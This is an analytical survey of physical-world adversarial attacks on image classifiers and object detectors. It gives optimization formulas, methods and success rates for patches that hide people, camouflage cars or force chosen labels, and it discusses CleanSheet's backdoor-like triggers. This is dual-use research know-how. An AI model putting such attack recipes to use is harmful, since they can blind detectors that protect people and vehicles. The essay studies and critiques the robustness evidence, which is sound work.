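Optimizing through the camera more than doubled the effect on the source detector in both cases but added only a few points on the other detectors. These small gains could be chance, since there were four objects and the results were very uneven. An attacker can apparently solve the capture problem for one camera without solving most of the model-transfer problem.

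### A game against the camera's settings

Wei and colleagues wanted a patch that would hide a person from a detector whatever camera took the picture. When they photographed the same scene with several cameras, the detector's confidence varied widely for a person carrying a patch but stayed fairly stable for a person without one.

They trained a network to imitate an ISP, using 2,270 examples from an open-source ISP simulator. The network takes an image and six settings, which control colour, tone and denoising, and predicts the picture that an ISP with those settings would produce. Unlike the simulator, it provides gradients for both the patch and the settings. In simplified notation, Wei and colleagues then solve

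$$\max_P \; \min_\Theta \; L\big(g(x, f_{\text{ISP}}(P;\Theta)),\, y\big)$$

Here $P$ is the patch, $\Theta$ the six settings, $f_{\text{ISP}}$ the imitation ISP, $x$ a photograph of people, $g$ the detector and $y$ the correct answer. The loss $L$ is large when the detector is wrong. The optimization alternates between changing the patch to increase the loss, with the settings fixed, and searching for the settings that reduce the loss most, with the patch fixed.

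EOT would instead average over random settings, so a patch could fail completely on a few of them if it did well on the rest. Optimizing for the worst settings targets those failures. The inner minimum has the same form as the one in Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a robust feature, with ISP settings in place of pixel changes. But a robust feature must also predict labels on natural images, and the formula doesn't require that of the patch.

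Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation does not include exposure time, aperture or sensor sensitivity. It also processes the patch alone, before the software places it in the photograph. A real ISP processes the whole scene, after distance has shrunk the patch to fewer pixels. The simulated denoising therefore acts on the patch at the wrong scale, and the simulated colours can't depend on the background.

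### Six cameras and one detector

For the physical test, one participant carried a patch and another stood nearby without one. Wei and colleagues took five pictures with each of six cameras in each of four sessions, which gave 20 images of each patch per camera. An attack succeeded if the detector missed the person with the patch. A box around only half of the body still counted as a detection.

They compared their patch with AdvPatch, designed by Thys and colleagues, and with T-SEA, a later patch intended to transfer between detectors. They also tested two reduced versions of their own method, one without an ISP model and one that used random ISP settings instead of searching for the worst ones.

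| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AdvPatch | 20% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 17.5% |
| T-SEA | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| No ISP model | 55% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 75% | 70.0% |
| Random ISP settings | 75% | 65% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 50% | 68.3% |
| Full method | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% | 95.8% |

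One image changes a camera's success rate by five percentage points, and images from the same session are probably alike, so small differences between cameras mean little. The overall result is still convincing because the full method succeeded in 115 of 120 images taken with cameras that were not used to make the patch, while the random-noise patch never succeeded.

Wei and colleagues optimized and tested their patches on the same detector, a version of YOLOv5, so their experiment shows transfer across cameras but does not test transfer across models.

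### Where the gain came from

The version without an ISP model succeeded in 70.0% of images, four times the rate of AdvPatch, so about two thirds of the full method's lead over AdvPatch must come from something other than the ISP model.

The source model may be part of the explanation. Thys and colleagues made AdvPatch for YOLOv2, an older detector. If Wei and colleagues used the patch as published, it had to transfer to a new model as well as to new cameras. AdvPatch hid only 19.7% of people even in the digital test, which involved no camera. T-SEA, by contrast, hid 44.5% digitally but almost nobody in the photographs. Wei and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to make the detector draw several boxes around a person, any of which counts as a detection.

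The version with random settings had a slightly lower average success rate than the one with no ISP model, and the same 30-point gap between its best and worst cameras. Wei and colleagues, judging partly from example photographs, describe it as stronger and steadier, but the success rates don't support this. In this experiment, simulating the camera helped only when the optimization searched for the worst settings. That would be a serious limitation of EOT, because averaging can fail even when the simulation includes the right kind of disturbance. But there was only one patch per version, and another run of the same method might have produced a noticeably better or worse one.

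Results on compressed photographs make the value of the camera model harder to judge. When Wei and colleagues applied JPEG compression to the photographs, success rose to 90.8% without the ISP model and 89.2% with random settings, while the full method fell slightly to 93.3%. Its lead over the version with no ISP model shrank from about 26 percentage points to 2.5. They present these results as evidence that compression does not protect the detector. The results also suggest that many of the simpler patches had failed only narrowly, so that a slight change to the picture could make them succeed. The reason for the rise in success is unclear, because compression had almost no effect on the detector's accuracy in the digital tests, with or without these patches.

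The digital tests also cast doubt on the premise that ISPs generally weaken patches. The full method hid 57.4% to 73.8% of people under four simulated ISP settings, compared with 54.4% without an ISP. AdvPatch hid 22.9% to 38.3% with an ISP and 19.7% without one, and even random noise did slightly better under every setting. These four settings mostly made the patches more effective, though others might weaken them.

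### Following one patch through a scene

A test with six cameras still covers only a few viewpoints. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) measured how one fixed patch performs as the viewpoint changes. They reconstructed a real scene in 3D from ordinary photographs, attached the patch to an object in the reconstruction, and rendered the scene from new positions.

To check the method, they attached printed patches to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs per scene. They then rendered the reconstruction from the same positions. For comparison, they pasted a geometrically transformed patch onto clean renderings, much as EOT does. The table shows how often the vision transformer they had used to make the patches gave the target label.

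| Distance and viewing angle | Photographs | Pasted patch | 3D reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m, 45° or more | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 m, 45° or more | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| 3 m or more, under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| All photographs | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

For close views from the side, the pasted patch predicted frequent success, but the real patch almost never worked. The reconstruction predicted those views correctly, but its overall agreement was close partly because errors in different groups cancelled. Beyond 3 metres, it overestimated success by about 15 to 17 percentage points, and the pasted patch was more accurate. Distance alone does not easily explain the jump from 0.2% to 66.9% at similar angles, and the groups may contain different objects.

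Yuan and Zhang then used 59 reconstructed scenes to test which parts of EOT help. Without EOT, the patches worked almost only near the view used to make them. Strong random changes widened the range of successful views considerably, but even stronger ones added little. Nearly all of the improvement came from geometric changes. Patches made to withstand only blur, noise and compression, or only reduced resolution and rounding of pixel values, failed from most positions.

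Camera processing may still matter, because the test varied the camera's position, direction, zoom and framing but did not simulate different ISPs. A patch prepared for changes in camera processing therefore had little chance to benefit. Yuan and Zhang list sensor-specific processing among the factors they left out. Their results show which views a patch can survive, while the six-camera test by Wei and colleagues concerns what happens after light enters the camera.

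### Coarse patterns and robust features

Bagley and colleagues restrict the pattern instead of simulating the camera. At every step of the optimization, their method groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into superpixels and gives each superpixel its average colour. If a superpixel contains $n$ pixels, changing one of them by 1 changes the whole superpixel by $1/n$. The optimization therefore follows the average gradient over each superpixel, and detail finer than a superpixel cancels out. The superpixels can change shape as the colours change.

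In digital tests, the best superpixel patch lowered YOLOv2's average precision to 16.3%, compared with 25.0% for AdvPatch and 92.2% for random noise. Grouping the pixels only after optimization gave 30.6%, so the grouping has to happen during optimization. The best patch had 3,600 superpixels, about as many areas of colour as a 60-by-60 image has pixels, so it was coarser than an ordinary patch but still fairly detailed.

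Bagley and colleagues conclude that "coarser, more robust features" deserve further study. They use "robust" in its everyday sense, but their constraint might also favour robust features in the technical sense. The constraint rules out fine non-robust features, such as the one-pixel checkerboard, but not coarse ones, such as the faint broad shading.

There is only weak evidence that superpixel patches transfer better between models, as they should if superpixels made them rely on features that many models share. Averaged over seven detectors that Bagley and colleagues had not used in the optimization, precision was 60.2% with AdvPatch and 55.9% and 59.0% with their two superpixel patches. The second superpixel patch was the strongest on YOLOv2 but hardly better than AdvPatch on the other detectors. In the physical tests on unseen detectors, they considered the remaining effect too weak to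 report. They suggest optimizing on several models at once, which would address model transfer directly.

The experiments by Yuan and Zhang give another reason to doubt that a patch must contain robust features if it still works when photographed. They moved patches optimized for an object in one scene to the same kind of object in other scenes, such as from one book to another. The target label then appeared hardly more often than with no patch. A patch that contained strong, generally useful evidence for the target class should have kept some of its effect. These patches had worked from different angles and distances in their original scenes, apparently by exploiting something specific to those scenes. Brown and colleagues had avoided this problem by optimizing over many backgrounds.

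Optimizing on several models can produce patterns that work on all of them, but that success doesn't identify the features involved. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) used several models to design a camouflage for a scale-model vehicle, and reports physical success rates of 66% to 73% across three groups of models. In simulation, the camouflage also worked on vehicles of other shapes, which the paper attributes to semantic features shared by the whole class. That is plausible, but the optimization had already favoured patterns that affected several models, whatever features they used. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* optimized patches on two detectors and found that they worked on others, and that they still worked after being printed and photographed. To connect such results with robust features, researchers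 would need to compare patterns that work equally well when photographed but differ in how much they rely on those features.

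## Perturbations built from another class's robust features

Knowing that a pattern still works when photographed, or on an unseen model, doesn't tell us which features it uses. Wang, Chou and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that surveyed physical attacks, started with the features. Their Robust Feature Coverage Attack, presented in *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples*, tries to build a perturbation out of robust features, and they then tested whether the result survives a camera and transfers to other models. For example, to make models label a photograph of a swan as a teapot, the attack looks for robust features of teapots and lays them over the parts of the photograph that identify the swan. The attacker needs to know the dataset and have several source models, but never sees the target model's internals.

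### The premises and the evidence for them

The argument's premises are that robust features survive printing and photography, that different models share them, and that an attacker can superimpose them on an image's own predictive features.

Wang and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which marks the regions of a picture that contribute most to a model's answer, to show that robust features survive being photographed. On a clean picture of a black swan, ResNet-50 relied mainly on the texture of the feathers. When they added random noise, the marked region moved to the neck, head and beak, and they conclude that the robust features are there. The marked regions in photographs taken from several distances and angles largely matched those in the noisy picture.

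This evidence is thin because it consists of a few example pictures, and the paper gives no measure of how closely the regions overlap. Grad-CAM also shows which parts of an image a model relies on, but not which features it uses there. For a ResNet-50 and a 224-by-224-pixel image, the map usually has only 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. The outline of a beak and a faint checkerboard on top of it would highlight the same cell. The photographs also contained no adversarial pattern, so at most they show that a model can still find a swan in a photograph.

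Wang and colleagues cite as evidence of sharing that ResNet-50, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 produced similar maps for the same photograph. But two models can use different properties of the same beak. All three are also convolutional networks and the attack's source models, so their agreement is weak evidence about an unseen vision transformer.

The earlier experiments by Springer and colleagues on slightly robust source models and by Li and colleagues on training methods support this premise better. However, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data* that different models may learn different robust features. They designed CleanSheet, the closest predecessor of the coverage attack, and give this difference as one reason their early patterns failed on unseen models.

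Wang and colleagues also say that non-robust features vary from model to model. They cite Ilyas and colleagues, who argued nearly the opposite, that models share these features. The attack can still work if models share non-robust features, as long as they share robust features more widely.

The only evidence that an attacker can cover one class's features with another's is that the attack succeeds. How strongly its success supports this premise depends on what the attack optimizes.

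### Finding features of the target class

The attack uses an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks trained to compress and rebuild pictures. The encoder $E$ turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its code, and the decoder $D$ turns a code back into a picture. Wang and colleagues search for a code $f_t$ that represents the target class:

$$f_t = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{CE}\big(M_i(D(f)+\delta),\, y_t\big), \qquad f_0 = E(x), \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

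The search starts from $f_0$, the code of real pictures $x$ of the target class. At each step, the decoder generates a picture from the current code $f$, noise $\delta$ changes each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, and $N$ source models $M_1$ to $M_N$ classify the result. The cross-entropy loss $L_{CE}$ is low when a model gives the target class $y_t$ a high probability. Reducing the average loss therefore favours a picture that all the source models assign to the target class despite the noise.

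Wang and colleagues introduce this step with a version of Ilyas and colleagues' worst-case definition of a robust feature, but the search they describe only adds noise, without looking for the worst noise. The faint checkerboard from the earlier example is a textbook non-robust feature, yet it could easily pass such a test because random noise barely changes its score.

The decoder and the search's starting point may do more to exclude fragile features. Decoders tend to lose pixel-level detail, so this one may be unable to produce a one-pixel checkerboard. The search starts from real pictures, for example of teapots, so the code already encodes a teapot's shape before any optimization.

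Neither would exclude the faint broad shading from the same example, which a decoder can draw easily and noise hardly affects. Judging by their accuracy, the source models also seem to be ordinary ones, which respond to both robust and non-robust features. The coverage attack lacks the adversarially trained model that Ilyas and colleagues used as a filter, and the paper doesn't report a direct test of whether the features the attack finds meet the definition.

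### Blending them into another picture

Before adding the new features, the attack weakens those of the clean image. It takes the image's code $f_c$ and measures how strongly each entry affects the source models' loss for the correct class $y$:

$$S = F\left(\left|\nabla_{f_c} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(M_i(D(f_c)),\, y\big)\right|\right), \qquad f_c' = (1-S)\circ f_c$$

A large gradient means the classification depends heavily on that entry. $F$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\circ$ means multiplication entry by entry. The step is supposed to shrink the important entries most and leave the others nearly intact.

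But the formula weakens every entry by at least half, even one that doesn't affect the classification. The sigmoid of 0 is 0.5 and the absolute value of a gradient is never negative, so $S$ is always at least 0.5. If the gradients are small, say around 0.01, $S$ is about 0.5025 and the attack weakens everything almost equally. The software may rescale the gradients first, which would make the step more selective. Without rescaling, the attack is closer to fading the whole picture than to covering particular features.

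The attack then adds the target features, multiplied by learned weights $\alpha$, and the decoder draws the mixture. A mask $m$ blends this drawing with the clean image $x_c$:

$$x' = m \circ D(\alpha\circ f_t + f_c') + (1-m)\circ x_c$$

The mask sets how much of the drawing replaces each clean pixel, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 0.4 in the clean image and 0.8 in the drawing, a mask value of 0.5 gives 0.6. At the end, the attacker can multiply the mask by a transparency setting $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.6$, the mask value drops to 0.3 and the pixel becomes 0.52.

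The optimization adjusts $\alpha$ and $m$ together to minimize the sum of two losses:

$$L_{adv} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(w_1 L\big(M_i(x'), y_t\big) - w_2 L\big(M_i(x'), y_c\big)\Big)$$

$$L_{cog} = w_3\|m\|_1 + w_4\,TV(m) - w_5\,SSIM(x', x_c)$$

The numbers $w_1$ to $w_5$ are fixed weights. $L_{adv}$ falls as the source models give more probability to the target class and less to the correct class $y_c$. $L_{cog}$ falls as the mask becomes smaller and smoother and the altered image becomes more similar to the clean one. $TV$ is total variation, and $SSIM$ is a standard measure of the structural similarity of two images. These terms are meant to remove every change that the attack doesn't need. They are penalties, so no fixed budget limits how much a pixel can change.

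These formulas contain no noise, blur or change of viewpoint. At this stage the attack optimizes directly against three source models, much as an ordinary perturbation attack does, so it could bring back fragile features that the first stage had avoided. How easily this happens depends on the weights $\alpha$. If every entry has its own unrestricted weight, a weight of −0.15 can turn a 2 into −0.3, and the optimization can turn the code of a teapot into almost any other code, so the teapot would be only a starting point. Limiting the weights to between 0 and 1, or using one weight for each position in the picture, would keep the mixture much closer to a teapot. The paper's formulas are consistent with any of these choices.

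### What happened to the prints

For the digital test, Wang and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a random wrong class as its target. For the physical test, they printed 100 of the altered images at 10 by 10 centimetres, photographed each with an iPhone 14 from 10 centimetres away, and resized the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels. They used ResNet-50, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 as source models and nine others as unseen models.

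The table shows how often each model gave the correct label for clean images and the target label for altered images.

| Model | Clean files | Clean photos | Altered files | Altered photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (source) | 76% | 60% | 100% | 87% |
| VGG-16 (source) | 72% | 56% | 99% | 92% |
| DenseNet-121 (source) | 74% | 58% | 99% | 71% |
| ResNet-101 | 77% | 62% | 59% | 38% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 79% | 64% | 65% | 60% |
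| Wide ResNet-101 | 79% | 68% | 43% | 39% |
| VGG-19 | 72% | 61% | 96% | 67% |
| DenseNet-169 | 76% | 63% | 74% | 69% |
| DenseNet-201 | 77% | 65% | 79% | 59% |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 76% | 66% | 40% | 28% |
| GoogLeNet | 70% | 59% | 30% | 23% |
| ViT-B/32 | 76% | 63% | 18% | 14% |

Photographing the images also lowered average accuracy on clean ones from 75% to 62%. These errors add little to the success rates directly, because a model that misclassifies a clean photograph will rarely predict the target class out of a thousand. But the original object was harder to recognize in the photographs, which may have made the models more likely to predict the target class when the image was perturbed.

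On the source models, clean images kept 78% of their accuracy when photographed, and the altered images kept 84% of their success. The planted class thus survived the camera about as well as real objects did, as would be expected if the pattern consisted of robust features. This is the paper's best evidence for the first premise, although a strong, coarse pattern of some other kind might survive equally well.

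Wang and colleagues compared four other attacks, using the same three source models for each. TPA adds a textured patch, and RFLA imitates reflected light. The Copy/Paste attack comes from *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021), which describes such attacks as pasting a natural feature into a natural image. CleanSheet adds the same pattern to every picture. The averages below are calculated from the success rates for the individual models.

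| Attack | Source models, files | Source models, photos | Unseen models, files | Unseen models, photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy/Paste | 78% | 39% | 21% | 14% |
| TPA | 92% | 45% | 15% | 10% |
| RFLA | 87% | 45% | 25% | 16% |
| CleanSheet | 94% | 46% | 40% | 19% |
| Coverage attack | 99% | 83% | 56% | 44% |

The coverage attack beat CleanSheet, its best rival, by 44% to 19% on photographs shown to unseen models. With 100 prints, the rate for a single model can easily be off by 10 percentage points, but the coverage attack came first on all nine unseen models, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

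Much of the coverage attack's lead over its rivals appeared only when the images were photographed. On unseen models, it succeeded 1.4 times as often as CleanSheet with the original files and 2.3 times as often with photographs. Photographing the images cut the rivals' success by about half even on the source models. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the attack survives being photographed than that it transfers across models.

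The comparison isn't entirely even, because CleanSheet's single pattern has to work on any picture, while the coverage attack computes a new one for each picture and weakens that picture's own features. RFLA is designed for real reflected light, but the physical test apparently used prints of it, as it did for the other attacks.

### How widely the models share the pattern

Six of the nine unseen models belong to the same families as the source models or are close variants. On photographs, the coverage attack succeeded on these six 55% of the time on average, compared with 22% for the other three, ShuffleNet, GoogLeNet and ViT. The 44% average across all nine would have been lower with a more varied set of models.

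The ViT result suggests that the pattern isn't made mainly of widely shared robust features. ViT correctly classified the real object in 63% of the clean photographs, slightly more often than the source models did, but it assigned the planted class to only 14% of the altered ones, compared with 83% for the source models. If the altered images contained teapot features that models generally use, ViT should have classified them as teapots more often. A large part of the effect seems to depend on features, or ways of using them, that ViT doesn't share with the source models.

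Results on digital files give a second reason to doubt that the coverage attack makes full use of shared features. The attack made ViT predict the target label 18% of the time, using three source models and no fixed limit on the change. Springer and colleagues had reached about a third with a single slightly robust source and a strict limit. The comparison is rough because the ViT models and test images may differ, and because the coverage attack gives up some success to make the change less visible. Wang and colleagues cite that earlier work but don't include its method among the attacks they compare. Printing those perturbations would have tested robust features more directly than comparing against patches and imitation light.

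If the Copy/Paste patches contained natural features of the target class, those features should have been robust and widely shared, yet the patches succeeded on unseen models in only 21% of files. A patch leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, so the original object can still determine the model's prediction. Some of the coverage attack's success may come from weakening that object rather than from the features it adds.

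### Distance, angle and the single phone

Wang and colleagues also varied the camera's distance and angle. On unseen models, the coverage attack's success rate fell from 44% at 10 centimetres to 41% at 15 and 38% at 20. CleanSheet's fell proportionally more over the same range, from 19% to 12%.

Both attacks lost about the same proportion of their success as the viewing angle increased. On unseen models, the coverage attack succeeded in 39% of photographs at 15 degrees, 35% at 30 degrees and 22% at 45 degrees. The 45-degree figure is half its rate at 10 centimetres in the main test. CleanSheet succeeded in 9% at 45 degrees, also about half its main-test rate. On the source models, both attacks kept about two thirds of their success at 45 degrees. The coverage attack is far ahead at every angle because its success rate starts higher.

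The range of distances is also very short. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 10-centimetre print at 20 centimetres spans 500 pixels, more than twice the 224 that the model receives, so the sensor could still record all the detail in the print. If Wang and colleagues resized the whole photograph without cropping it to the print, the print took up less of the model's input at 20 centimetres, and that alone could explain the decline. Neither case resembles a road sign or a vehicle several metres away, where sensors blend fine detail.

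All the photographs were taken with one iPhone 14, which nobody had considered when making the patterns. The attack therefore worked on one new camera, but this result does not show how much its success varies between cameras. Phan and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues, found that this variation can be large. Testing AdvPatch with only one of Wei and colleagues' six cameras would have given a misleading answer, and the same could be true of the coverage attack. Photographing the same 100 prints with five other cameras would take little work and would show how much its success varies.

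### CleanSheet and features from the training data

Ge and colleagues say that their attack, CleanSheet, also uses robust features, but it obtains them differently. They wanted one pattern, called a trigger, that makes a model give the target label to any picture. The idea comes from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker slips pictures with a trigger and a false label into a model's training data. Ge and colleagues argue that this tampering is unnecessary, because the model already learns a usable trigger from ordinary pictures of the target class.

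The argument treats a picture as a list of features, one for each class. A picture of an elephant might have an elephant feature of strength 1 and an aeroplane feature of strength 0.3. To make the model answer "aeroplane", a trigger must raise the aeroplane feature above 1, and adding more than 1 is always enough. An ordinary picture of an aeroplane might have an aeroplane feature of 1 and an elephant feature of 0.4. Multiplying both by 2.5 gives an aeroplane feature of 2.5 and an elephant feature of 1, without changing which is largest. These are the features of an elephant with a strong aeroplane trigger added, so training on normal aeroplanes has the same effect as training on elephants with a trigger and a false label.

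This argument works for any feature that predicts the class, robust or not, including the faint checkerboard. Ge and colleagues also use "robust" differently from Ilyas and colleagues, calling an elephant's ears, tusks and trunk robust features and the background non-robust. Under the formal definition, the background can be robust and a texture on the trunk non-robust.

CleanSheet places the trigger $\Delta$ on a picture with a mask $M$ and minimizes

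$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[L\big(f((1-M)\circ x + M\circ\Delta),\, y_t\big) + \lambda\, D(M)\Big]$$

The first term makes the source model $f$ give the target label to as many pictures as possible, and the second keeps the mask small. Triggers made this way with ordinary source models often failed on unseen models, so Ge and colleagues added two techniques. The first, competitive distillation, trains four source models at the same time. After each round, the most accurate model becomes the teacher, and the others learn from its class probabilities as well as from the labels. They optimize the trigger while the models are still training, so it can't overfit to one fixed set of weights. The second technique, borrowed from meta-learning, passes the trigger from model to model, improves it on each one, and averages the resulting versions.

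Tests with and without each technique show that both raise the success rate. On CIFAR-10, the average success rate over four target models was 42% with neither technique, 75% with distillation alone, 78% with the sequential method alone, and 97% with both. On ImageNet, it rose from 42% with neither to 71% with both. For ImageNet, Ge and colleagues counted a success if the target class was among the model's five most likely answers.

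The ablation is good evidence that a varied and changing set of source models helps a trigger transfer. It doesn't show that robust features are the reason, because the same variety would also favour non-robust features that many models share. A comparison with two older universal perturbations has the same weakness. They averaged 30% and 38% on CIFAR-10, compared with 98% for CleanSheet. Ge and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of feature, but each older perturbation came from a single source model and had a strict size limit.

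Some of their other results suggest that the triggers capture something general about the classes. When the source and target models learned from separate halves of the training data, the trigger still succeeded 94% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 76% on CIFAR-100. Ge and colleagues also report that the triggers visibly contain parts of the target class. On ImageNet, however, optimizing the trigger directly on the target model raised success for one ResNet from 54% to 99%, so features specific to the model still made a large difference.

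In the most informative test, Ge and colleagues tried the triggers on seven adversarially trained CIFAR-100 models. The triggers succeeded between 6% and 34% of the time, compared with an average of 97.5% on ordinary models. Ge and colleagues present adversarial training as a possible defence, but the result also helps explain why the triggers work. Adversarially trained models depend more on robust features, so a trigger made mostly of such features should have kept much of its effect. The success rates are still well above the 1% expected by chance, so the triggers probably contain some robust features, but much of their effect on ordinary models must come from something else. Wang and colleagues report in the preprint of their paper that the coverage attack did better in a similar test, with more than 50% success on its own source models after adversarial training.

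CleanSheet's original physical test was easier than the later one that compared it with the coverage attack. Ge and colleagues printed 100 altered CIFAR-10 images at 4 by 4 centimetres, photographed them with an iPhone 12, cropped out the images and reduced them to 32 by 32 pixels. The attack succeeded 68.2% of the time on average across ten models, with a range of 52% to 81%. Each image pixel was 1.25 millimetres wide on paper, compared with about 0.45 millimetres in the prints of the coverage attack, and there were only ten classes. These differences may explain why CleanSheet did so much worse in the later test.

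### Robust features or something else

The coverage attack differs from an ordinary perturbation in at least five ways. It generates its pattern with a decoder, starts from real pictures of the target class, adds noise during the first stage, uses three source models, and has no fixed limit on the size of the change. Each difference could help a pattern survive or transfer, whether or not the pattern consists of robust features. Wang and colleagues put their ablations in a supplement, and the comparisons in the main paper change all five at once.

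The decoder is the most obvious rival explanation. If it can't produce fine detail, its patterns will be fairly coarse, and coarse patterns survive blur and resizing better. A test could use the same decoder but start from a random code, add no noise, and optimize only for success on the source models. If the resulting patterns survived printing as well, the search for robust features would have contributed little. A second test could start from pictures of the target class but skip the search, to show whether blending in a photograph of a teapot is enough.

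Coarse structure can make an attack transfer well. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes FogFool, an attack that adds fog-like patterns to aerial images. On one dataset, its average transfer success rate was 83.7%, higher than that of any attack it was compared with. The paper attributes this to the fog shifting the internal features of different models in similar ways. Fog isn't a feature of any particular class of scene, so the attack transfers without borrowing another class's robust features. Pushing a model towards one chosen class, as the coverage attack does, is harder and probably requires some evidence for that class.

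Success also depends on the size of the change. In a digital test on road signs, CleanSheet's success on one MobileNet fell from 99.5% with the trigger at full strength to 62.6% at half strength and 18.4% at one fifth. A fair comparison between two kinds of feature would therefore keep the size of the change equal. The coverage attack scored as less visible than the four attacks it was compared with, but it was also optimized for one of the two visibility scores. It is less clear how it compares with an ordinary perturbation of the same strength from the same three source models, because Wang and colleagues didn't include one.

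Physical adversarial examples may not need large visible changes. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) set out to make physical examples that people cannot see. If a faint perturbation can survive capture by a camera when optimized to do so, its survival doesn't prove that it contains robust features, as the earlier example of faint shading also suggests.

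Researchers could test the role of robust features more directly by repeating the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with the altered images from this attack. They could also measure how often unseen adversarially trained models recognize the planted class. If those models recognized it more often than ordinary unseen models do, robust features would be a much more convincing explanation.

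No independent group seems to have repeated the physical test, which used about the simplest possible setup, a flat print photographed from 10 to 20 centimetres away. Physical attacks often do worse under new conditions. *REAP* (2023), a large benchmark for patch attacks on object detectors, found that existing attacks failed on most of its realistic images, although success rates on simpler benchmarks had been close to 100%.

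## Detectors, vision-language models and robots

The coverage attack and CleanSheet both push an image classifier towards one chosen wrong class, and that class's robust features are an obvious tool for doing this. Many physical attacks have a different goal and target systems that work differently.

A detector scores thousands of candidate boxes in each picture and reports those with enough confidence. To hide a car, a pattern must lower the confidence of every box that covers the car, because the detector still finds it if one box remains. The detector doesn't have to report another object instead, so the pattern may not need features of another class. A vision-language model answers questions about a picture in words, so researchers have to decide which answers count as errors. The prompt also influences which parts of the picture matter. A robot policy turns camera images and an instruction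 into movements, and those movements affect the next images, so a small error can grow or the robot can correct it. A task can also fail for reasons unrelated to the features in a pattern.

Hiding an object or making a robot fail resembles an untargeted attack. Success at either is therefore weaker evidence for the robust-feature account than making an unseen model produce a specific output chosen by the attacker.

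### Hiding objects from detectors

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* optimized its car camouflage on four detectors at once. It chose them from a larger pool by comparing their gradients on the same images. It started with the two detectors whose gradients were least similar, then repeatedly added the one least similar to those already chosen. One loss term lowers the confidence of every box that overlaps the car enough, whatever class the detector gives it. Another weakens and evens out the detectors' internal activations within the car's outline.

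For the physical test, the researchers covered a 1:18 scale model car with patterned film and counted the attack as successful when a detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%. The success rate was 65.71% on the source detectors, 72.76% on a group of convolutional detectors and 70.63% on a group of vision transformers. The pattern clearly transferred, since a camouflage that had overfitted to its source detectors should have done worse on the other groups. The absolute rates are harder to judge because the paper doesn't report how often confidence falls below 50% for the same car in ordinary paint. It gives the confidence for an unaltered car only beside some of its photographs. Biton and colleagues found that detectors can miss a toy car even without a pattern.

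The paper argues that the camouflage disrupts features shared by different networks. Its main evidence is a test in simulation that removed the loss on internal activations. The attack's success rate fell from 82.1% to 68.8% on the convolutional detectors and from 80.0% to 64.9% on the transformers, but it fell even more on the source detectors, from 76.8% to 57.9%. The loss therefore strengthened the attack on all three groups, which it could do without disrupting shared features in particular.

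A test on other tasks is more informative. The researchers optimized one camouflage on two detectors, then tried it on segmentation models and measured the overlap between the predicted and true outlines of the car. Overlap dropped from 85.1% to 54.7% on MaskFormer, from 83.8% to 71.4% on KNet, and only from 84.4% to 80.4% on SAN. The camouflage seems to disrupt some features that detection and segmentation share, though its effect varies widely between models. The paper did not test whether those shared features are robust, so that remains an assumption.

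*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* presents AdvAD, a method that adjusts the weight of each of its two source detectors during optimization. The experiments used every pair from a set of three detectors as sources, so each detector was the unseen one once. The table gives mean average precision (average precision averaged over all object classes) on digital images, where lower means a stronger attack.

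| Detector tested | Plain white patch | Patch from the other two detectors | Patches from pairs that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 53.8% | 28.2% | 23.6% and 33.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 45.6% | 33.9% | 29.3% and 28.3% |
| SSD | 52.1% | 32.1% | 21.0% and 29.0% |

The patches impaired detection much more than a white square did, even on the detector left out when computing the patch. The patch computed without YOLOv5 impaired its performance more than one of the two patches computed with it did. Three detectors are a small sample, but these results are good evidence that the patches exploit something the detectors have in common.

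The paper calls this "shared vulnerabilities" and does not investigate what they are. One of its checks gives little support to the idea that they are features of another class. AdvAD includes a loss term meant to align the patch with a target class. Removing that term weakened the patch on Faster R-CNN, one of its sources, where precision rose from 29.3% to 34.2%, but slightly strengthened it on SSD, the unseen detector, where precision fell from 32.1% to 30.3%. The paper shows printed patches only in example photographs and gives no success rate for them, so its figures don't measure how much of the transfer remains when a patch is printed and photographed.

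An older, larger comparison suggests that the choice of source model matters for detectors as well as classifiers. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024) evaluated 280 patches on 28 detectors and found that patches optimized on larger models transferred better. YOLOv9 and YOLOv10, the most recent models tested, were the hardest to fool, and their larger versions were the best sources. This resembles the advantage of slightly robust source models, but size and better training could explain it equally well.

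### Traffic signs and cars on sale

All these detectors are public models that researchers ran themselves. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs could consistently fool a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. This raised the question of whether other cars would behave the same way.

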